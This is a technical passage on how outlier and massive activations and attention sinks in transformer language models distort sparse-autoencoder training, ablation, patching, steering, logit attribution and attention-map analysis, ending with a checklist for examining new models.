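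Removing d₁ would halve the component along v and also leave an error of 870 along u, a direction unrelated to the outlier, which makes d₁ look important. Delisle and Tan measured each entry's importance by how much the language model's loss rose when they zeroed it. For the top 50 entries in four models, removing only the part perpendicular to PC1 reproduced 88% to 100% of the average rise in loss, so most of the rise came from perpendicular parts that no longer cancelled.

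The usual importance ranking is therefore least reliable for the entries it ranks highest. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 highest-ranked entries had no match in a second training run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 entries chosen at random. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active entries in the TopK autoencoders for three of these models had directions that overlapped with PC1.

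Adding a penalty on the total strength of the active entries largely fixes this. In the example, a single entry along v needs a total strength of only 1,000, compared with 2,000 for the tiles. With such a penalty in GPT-2, 94.9% of the top 50 entries recurred, up from 6.4%, and sparsity and error barely changed. Tiles therefore result from both the outliers and the training objective.

Some entries respond almost only to the start of a text. Llama-3.1-8B had 62 of them, and only 3% recurred between runs. An earlier informal post, *Really Strong Features Found in Residual Stream*, describes a direction in a small Pythia model that responds to the beginning and end of the first sentence. It was the most consistent direction across layers and model sizes. The post's author thought it might correspond to the outlier dimensions of the 2022 study but hadn't confirmed this. The description fits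 the spike tokens of LLaMA2-7B better than it fits those dimensions.

### What released autoencoders do about outliers

Developers of released autoencoders have mostly dealt with outliers by leaving certain tokens out of training. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (*Gemma Scope*, 2024) trained more than 400 autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 models without the start, end and padding tokens. For the instruction-tuned model, they also left out the fixed text before each user's message, because its vectors are much longer and identical in every document. He, Shu and colleagues (*Llama Scope*, 2024) left out the start and end tokens of Llama-3.1-8B.

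Both groups also multiplied all the vectors at a given location by the same number so that their average size matched a standard value. This makes layers easier to compare but doesn't reduce the influence of outliers, so the first token's share in the earlier example would still be 81%.

Giving each token its own scale has a much larger effect. *ScopeSAE* (2026) divides each token's squared error by that token's squared length. This would give every token in the example equal weight, so the first token's share would fall from 81% to 0.05%. But an outlier dimension would keep its influence, because it is large at many tokens. A coordinate of 60 alongside 4,095 others of variance 1 accounts for 47% of the squared length both before and after scaling. Per-token scales have the same limitation in 8-bit quantization.

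*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a suite for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, filters out extremely long activation vectors. These are most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token. The report doesn't give its cut-off, so Delisle and Tan tried removing vectors more than 5, 10 or 20 times the median length. At the layers they tested, each cut-off removed about 0.8% of the vectors.

They also compared the error outside PC1 with the total error for several suites. A ratio of 1 means that the total hides nothing:

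| Suite | Main protection against outliers | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Leaves out start, end and padding tokens | 1.02 to 1.05 |
| Llama Scope | Leaves out start and end tokens | 1.02 to 1.05 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders | Centers and scales each token's vector | About 1.03 (10.9 in the original units) |
| Qwen-Scope | Leaves out extremely long vectors | About 1.03 with a similar filter, 98.8 without |

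Gemma Scope 2, a newer suite from Google, had a ratio of 2.1. The reported error figures for most of these suites are therefore fair for the vectors the suites were designed for. The figures are misleading when someone applies an autoencoder to the tokens its developers left out, or measures its error in different units.

Suites also define reconstruction error differently. Gemma Scope divides the squared error by the variance around the mean vector. Llama Scope reports "explained variance" but divides by the squared length, without subtracting a mean, so reproducing a constant outlier can raise the score. If a coordinate were 60 at every token, the fixed vector b could reproduce it without any active dictionary entries and score 47%, while explaining none of the differences between tokens.

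Lieberum and colleagues rely mainly on another measure, the rise in the language model's loss when the autoencoder's output replaces the original vectors. This measure gives more weight to errors that affect predictions. It still depends on which tokens the evaluation includes, and Lieberum and colleagues leave the special tokens out of their averages.

### Leaving outliers out or keeping them in

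The main argument for excluding outliers is that they carry little information about any particular text. Shi and colleagues found that the first token's vector in Qwen3-4B keeps nearly the same direction and length across inputs once the massive activation has formed. An autoencoder that uses 63 of its 64 active entries to represent this vector has only one left for anything else.

One argument for keeping outliers is that removing them can cause damage, as in the Pythia-160M test by Fahradyan and colleagues. A dictionary trained without the first token may have no entry for the sink, so an analyst using it can't explain why a head is inactive in one text and active in another. The analyst also has to keep the original vectors at the excluded positions when testing the autoencoder inside the model.

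Delisle and Tan propose a compromise they call bypass. They subtract each vector's component along PC1, train the autoencoder on what remains, and add the component back before the language model continues, so the model still receives the signal for its attention sinks. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 entries that recur between runs rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Error outside PC1 fell in every model, by up to 33.9%.

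For an existing autoencoder, the paper suggests dropping the entries that overlap with PC1 from the importance ranking. This removed at most 4% of the entries and made the top 50 about as reproducible as bypass did, without retraining.

Bypass brought uneven practical gains. In a test that adjusted five of the top 50 entries to change whether a model preferred "is" or "are", bypass raised the success rate from 0% to 37.5% in Pythia-1.4B but only to 2.0% in Qwen-2.5-7B. When 20 entries were used to classify texts, it changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. Even with bypass, only 44% to 68% of all dictionary entries recurred across runs, so outliers explain why the most important entries were unstable but not why so many others were.

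Bypass also treats everything along PC1 as one number per token, which the autoencoder never breaks down. If ordinary tokens differ meaningfully along that direction, the dictionary won't show it. This risk is probably small when PC1 mostly separates the first token from the rest, as in Llama-3.1-8B. It is greater for outlier dimensions, which are large at many tokens and, in some models, help predict common words.

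## Effects on methods that change activations, and on reading attention maps

Reading a model's vectors can show what information they contain, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, researchers change the vectors and measure how the predictions change. Outliers complicate these experiments because they are large and often nearly constant, and because many later blocks depend on them. A change meant to remove one piece of information can therefore disable much of the model.

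### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

An ablation usually replaces part of the internal state, such as one coordinate or the output of one head, with zero, with its average over many texts, or with its value in another text chosen at random (resampling). If a coordinate has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average squared change is

> zero: μ² + σ²
>
> mean: σ²
>
> resampled: 2σ²

For an outlier dimension with a mean of −40 and a standard deviation of 5, these come to 1,625, 25 and 50. Zeroing the dimension changes the state 65 times as much as replacing it with its mean does, and 98% of that change comes from removing the mean, which is the same for every text and so carries no information about any particular one.

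Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from ablation. Deletion is the loss of information about the text. Spoofing is harm from the replacement value itself, which can make later blocks respond as if to a different text or put them in a state that never occurred in training. To minimize spoofing, they search for the replacement constant that does the least harm.

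One study tested attention heads and feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 small on sentences that end with a choice between two names. For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant did 11% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33% as much as using the mean, and 18% as much as resampling it from another input. All four replacements remove the same information, so the extra damage from the other three is spoofing, in which the inserted value disrupts later computation.

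That test wasn't about outliers, but massive activations are an extreme case of the same problem. In the LLaMA2 models, setting them to zero destroyed performance, while setting them to their averages did no harm, so nearly all the damage came from spoofing.

Zeroing doesn't always mislead. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for circuits (the sets of components responsible for a task) and reached the same conclusions with zero and mean ablation. But *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zeroing everything outside a circuit is so disruptive that the circuit needs more components to keep performing well.

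Mean ablation also has a trap, because its effect depends on which tokens enter the average. Suppose a coordinate is 2,600 at the first of 2,048 tokens and averages zero at the others:

| Replacement | New value at the first token | Massive activation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Removed |
| Mean over all tokens | 1.3 | Removed |
| Mean over first tokens only | About 2,600 | Kept |
| Random tokens from other texts | Almost always an ordinary value | Removed, but on average one token in the text receives 2,600 |
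| First token of another text | About 2,600 | Kept |

Replacing a massive activation with the average over all tokens in effect sets it to zero. Sun, Chen and colleagues instead averaged only the massive activations, which corresponds to the third row.

### Patching states between prompts

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies part of the state from one run into the other, and checks whether the prediction changes to match. For example, if copying part of the state from "The capital of France is" into the run on "The capital of Italy is" changes the answer from Rome to Paris, that part must carry information about the country.

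This reasoning fails if the patch also moves a massive activation. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop in a text is a spike token. Suppose one prompt begins "It rained." and the other "It rained today." Copying the third token's middle-layer state from the first prompt into the second gives "today" a massive activation, so the second prompt has an extra spike token. Copying in the other direction removes the massive activation at the first prompt's full stop. Either patch could change the attention of many heads for reasons unrelated to the question.

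The risk is lower in models that have massive activations only at the starting token, such as GPT-2 and MPT. It is higher in LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, where Sun, Chen and colleagues also found them at delimiters and words with little meaning. The digit "2" can also have them in some dates, so two prompts that differ only in a year may have different spike tokens.

This account of patching is an inference, but related experiments make it plausible. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) studied a Llama-based model in which some tokens in the middle of the sequence were attention sinks. Rotating their states away from the direction of the start-of-text marker removed both the sinks and the massive activations, and rotating an ordinary token's state towards that direction created both. Mao and colleagues produced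 massive activations from random vectors by making a single input coordinate large.

As a precaution, researchers usually choose prompts that share all but a few tokens, which Li and Janson describe as essential to this kind of comparison. This also keeps most spike tokens aligned, as long as the prompts share their first token and their delimiters.

Massive activations should also distort a common shortcut. Running the model once for every possible patch is expensive, so researchers often estimate a patch's effect by multiplying the change in the state by a gradient. Take a vector of 4,096 coordinates where one has the value x and the others have magnitude 0.5. Without gains, RMSNorm turns x into

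> 64x / √(x² + 32²)

Raising x from 0 to 2,600 raises the normalized value from 0 to 64. The gradient at x = 0 is 2, which predicts a rise of 5,200. The gradient at x = 2,600 is about 0.0000037, which predicts a rise of 0.01. Among other methods, Li and Subramani used one that averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. Averaging should reduce the error, but the size of the reduction depends on whether any of the points fall where the normalized value changes quickly.

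### Steering vectors of the wrong size

Steering adds a fixed vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer to change a model's behaviour, such as its tone or the task it performs. Analysts often set the vector's length relative to the average length of the residual stream vectors at that layer, and spike tokens can distort this average.

Suppose the first token's vector has a length of 3,000 and every other token's vector has a length of 32. The average length is about 33 over 2,048 tokens but 329 over ten, while the median is 32 in both cases. An analyst who scaled a steering vector to the average length on ten-token prompts would make it about ten times as long as an ordinary token's vector.

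Values from spike tokens can also end up in the steering vector, which is commonly computed by subtracting the average state on one set of prompts from the average on another. If the prompts in one set have 10 tokens and those in the other have 12, a value of 2,600 at the first token adds 260 to one average and 217 to the other. The difference of 43 is larger than the whole vector of an ordinary token, and it arises only because the prompts differ in length. Leaving spike tokens out of both averages avoids the problem.

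These are calculations, not measured failures. But there is experimental evidence that steering experiments need to control for the vector's length. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes steering vectors much larger than the models' natural activation changes, and compares them with other vectors of the same length. On its scale, patching the target activation through all later layers scores 1. In a Llama model, the intended vector scored 0.82, one for another task scored −0.03, and a random one scored −0.32. In a Qwen model, the intended vector scored 0.54 and one for another task scored 0.67, so the effect there wasn't specific to the intended task.

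### Direct logit attribution

The final residual-stream vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the blocks have written. Direct logit attribution uses this to divide the score of a predicted word among the blocks. If block b wrote cᵢ(b) to coordinate i, its contribution to the score of word w is

> (1 / r) · Σᵢ gᵢ · cᵢ(b) · U(w, i)

Here r is the root-mean-square size of the whole final vector, gᵢ is the gain of the last normalization, and U is the output matrix. The normalization divides every block's contribution by the same r, which a single outlier can raise. In a vector of 4,096 coordinates with variance 1, changing one coordinate to 60 raises r from 1 to 1.37 and shrinks all the contributions by 27%.

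Every block's contribution at a given token shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of blocks at that token stays the same. Comparisons between tokens or prompts are less reliable. A block could seem to matter less in one prompt only because the outlier there is larger.

The method can also miss the effect of the block that writes the outlier. If the gain or the output weights at that coordinate are close to zero, the method gives the block almost no credit for any word's score, but the block still makes the model less confident by shrinking the differences between scores. If two words' scores differ by 4, the model assigns the higher-scoring word about 55 times the probability of the other. Reducing the difference by 27%, to 2.92, lowers that ratio to about 19.

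At spike tokens, the contributions can also form very large opposing pairs, because an early block writes the massive activation and a late block cancels it. The pair's sum is more informative than either contribution alone. These effects all follow from the formula, but it doesn't show how large they are in practice.

### What attention weights leave out

An attention map shows how much weight each token gives to every earlier one. A head can give a sink most of its attention and still add almost nothing to the residual stream, because the sink's value vector is often close to zero. A large weight therefore does not always mean that the model is using that token's content. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) makes the same argument for diffusion language models.

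The standard correction comes from Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. They multiply each weight by the length of the vector that the head would add to the residual stream for that token:

> contribution of token j to token t = a(t, j) · ‖W_O · v(j)‖

Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT-base on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had found that BERT gives a lot of attention to the separator token that marks the end of a passage, but with the correction, the separator contributed little. Its attention weight and the length of its transformed vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the vector tended to be shorter in heads that gave the separator more weight. For ordinary words, the correlation was −0.06.

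The correction also showed that common words had shorter transformed vectors than rare ones (a rank correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and length), although attention weight was almost unrelated to frequency. In a German-to-English translation model, the corrected values matched words with their translations more accurately than the weights did.

*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found a similar mismatch in GPT-2, where tokens that receive little attention can have much longer value vectors. For example, an attention weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 20 contributes a vector of length 2, twice as long as the contribution from a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

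A large corrected value doesn't prove that the head uses the token's content. In LLaMA2-7B, spike tokens add nearly the same vector to the attention output in every text, so they can contribute a lot to the output without carrying any information about the text. Subtracting the average contribution over many texts would leave only the part that varies. A more direct test is to change the word at the sink position and see whether the head's output changes.

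### Removing heads that attend to sinks

If a head mostly attends to a sink and adds little to the residual stream, removing it should cost little. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, ranked heads by their average attention to the start-of-text marker and removed the highest-ranked ones. The table compares the results with Wanda-SP, an existing pruning method. Accuracy is the average over eight multiple-choice tests:

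| Model | Pruning ratio | Perplexity, intact | Perplexity, sink heads removed | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, sink heads removed | Accuracy, Wanda-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 10.21 | 11.27 | 64.8% | 64.1% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 17.31 | 19.87 | 64.9% | 64.3% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 10.18 | 13.61 | 71.6% | 69.4% | 57.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 7.71 | 20.55 | 67.3% | 63.1% | 57.2% |

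At the lower ratio, accuracy falls by less than a point. At 25%, the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B nearly triples, and its score on the MMLU knowledge test falls from 65.3% to 52.4%. Wanda-SP keeps perplexity at 10.75. The researchers set the heads' output weights to zero, so some of the damage may come from losing the small constant that each head supplied. Replacing each head's output with its mean would test this.

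Attention to the first token isn't the best guide to which heads are idle. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 ways to find idle heads in 14 models. They zeroed the heads each method picked and checked how many they could remove before MMLU accuracy fell by more than 1%. Attention to the first token identified 4.6% of heads on average, while the best alternative for each model identified 12.2%. This comparison somewhat favours the alternatives, because the researchers picked the best of 11 for each model after seeing the results.

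Still, one simple measure, the average length of a head's output relative to other heads in its layer, ranked first in 8 of the 14 models and in the top three in 13. In OLMo-2-7B, it identified 8.3% of heads, while attention to the first token identified 0.4%. This supports Kobayashi and colleagues' argument that attention weights alone don't show what a head contributes.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose the heads separately for each input, so their result doesn't mean that a developer could permanently delete 12% of them. Li's measurements show that a test on ordinary text could mark induction heads as useless even though they are active on other inputs. Induction heads continue repeated patterns by finding an earlier copy of the current token and attending to what followed it. On ordinary text, three of these heads in GPT-2 small gave 79% to 97% of their attention to the first token.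 When Li fed the model a random sequence twice, induction heads gave 84% to 93% of their attention in the second copy to the matching positions in the first.

*Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) likewise calls such heads dormant rather than redundant. It studies models with ALiBi, a way of encoding position that penalizes attention to distant tokens. Removing the collapsed heads barely affected performance, but resetting and briefly retraining them restored useful attention patterns.

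Other sink heads do matter. Sok and colleagues found that heads in some early layers of Llama-3.1-8B attend strongly to the marker, and that removing one sometimes lowers accuracy. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components in the circuits for all six of their tasks. One was a head in layer 4 that gave the marker 7.9 times as much attention as the rest of the prompt. A researcher who studied only one task could easily mistake this head for part of a mechanism specific to that task.

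*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) found that, in models that process sound and video, removing some heads improved performance, while removing others with similar amounts of sink attention reduced it. Attention to a sink is therefore a reason to test a head, but does not by itself justify discarding it.

### The start-of-text marker

TransformerLens, an open-source library that many researchers use for these experiments, adds a start-of-text marker to each prompt by default. Other software often follows the model's own tokenizer, which adds a marker for some models, such as Llama, but not for others, such as GPT-2. The same prompt can therefore produce different activations in two tools.

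Without a marker at the start, the first real word usually becomes the spike token, and normalization then removes most of the information about which word it was. Omitting the marker could therefore change the analysis of a prompt that starts with an important name, although this is an inference from how spike tokens behave.

The marker can change results. In the experiments described earlier, it affected how far a one-word change spread in Gemma 7B and which token had the massive activations in Mistral-7B.

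A marker can be essential even if many of the heads that attend to it aren't. Sok and colleagues use this distinction to explain why removing sink heads can do little damage to a model, while removing the marker from a model trained with it does a lot. Printing the list of tokens before an experiment and reporting whether it starts with a marker takes a few seconds and makes results easier to compare.

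### Checking a new model

These checks catch most of the problems above:

1. Plot the largest values by layer, token and coordinate over a few dozen texts. Search every position, because McClendon and colleagues found that the sink isn't always the first token. Kim and colleagues record the length of the longest token vector and the largest single value, which together make a quick first test. Keep the layers separate to see where the outliers begin and end.

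2. Compute kurtosis with and without the first token and any other spike tokens. Report the first token separately, since an average over a long text can hide it. If kurtosis stays well above 3 without the spike tokens, the model probably has outlier dimensions as well.

3. Repeat the main result with spike tokens excluded from the averages, training data and scores. Leave them in the model's input, because removing them there would also remove the attention sink.

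4. Repeat any zero ablation with the mean, calculated separately for spike tokens. If zero does great damage and the mean does little, the model needs the constant but not the information that varies between texts.

5. Ablate the same number of random coordinates as a control. Ordinary coordinates are small, so also add a random vector as long as the change that the main ablation made. When the ablation removes whole components, follow Li and Subramani and match the controls in number and type.

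6. Test more than one size and more than one family. Clamping the massive coordinates removed the sink in only one of the three models that Li tested, so a result from one model may not hold in the next. For comparing sizes, a family such as Pythia is the best choice.
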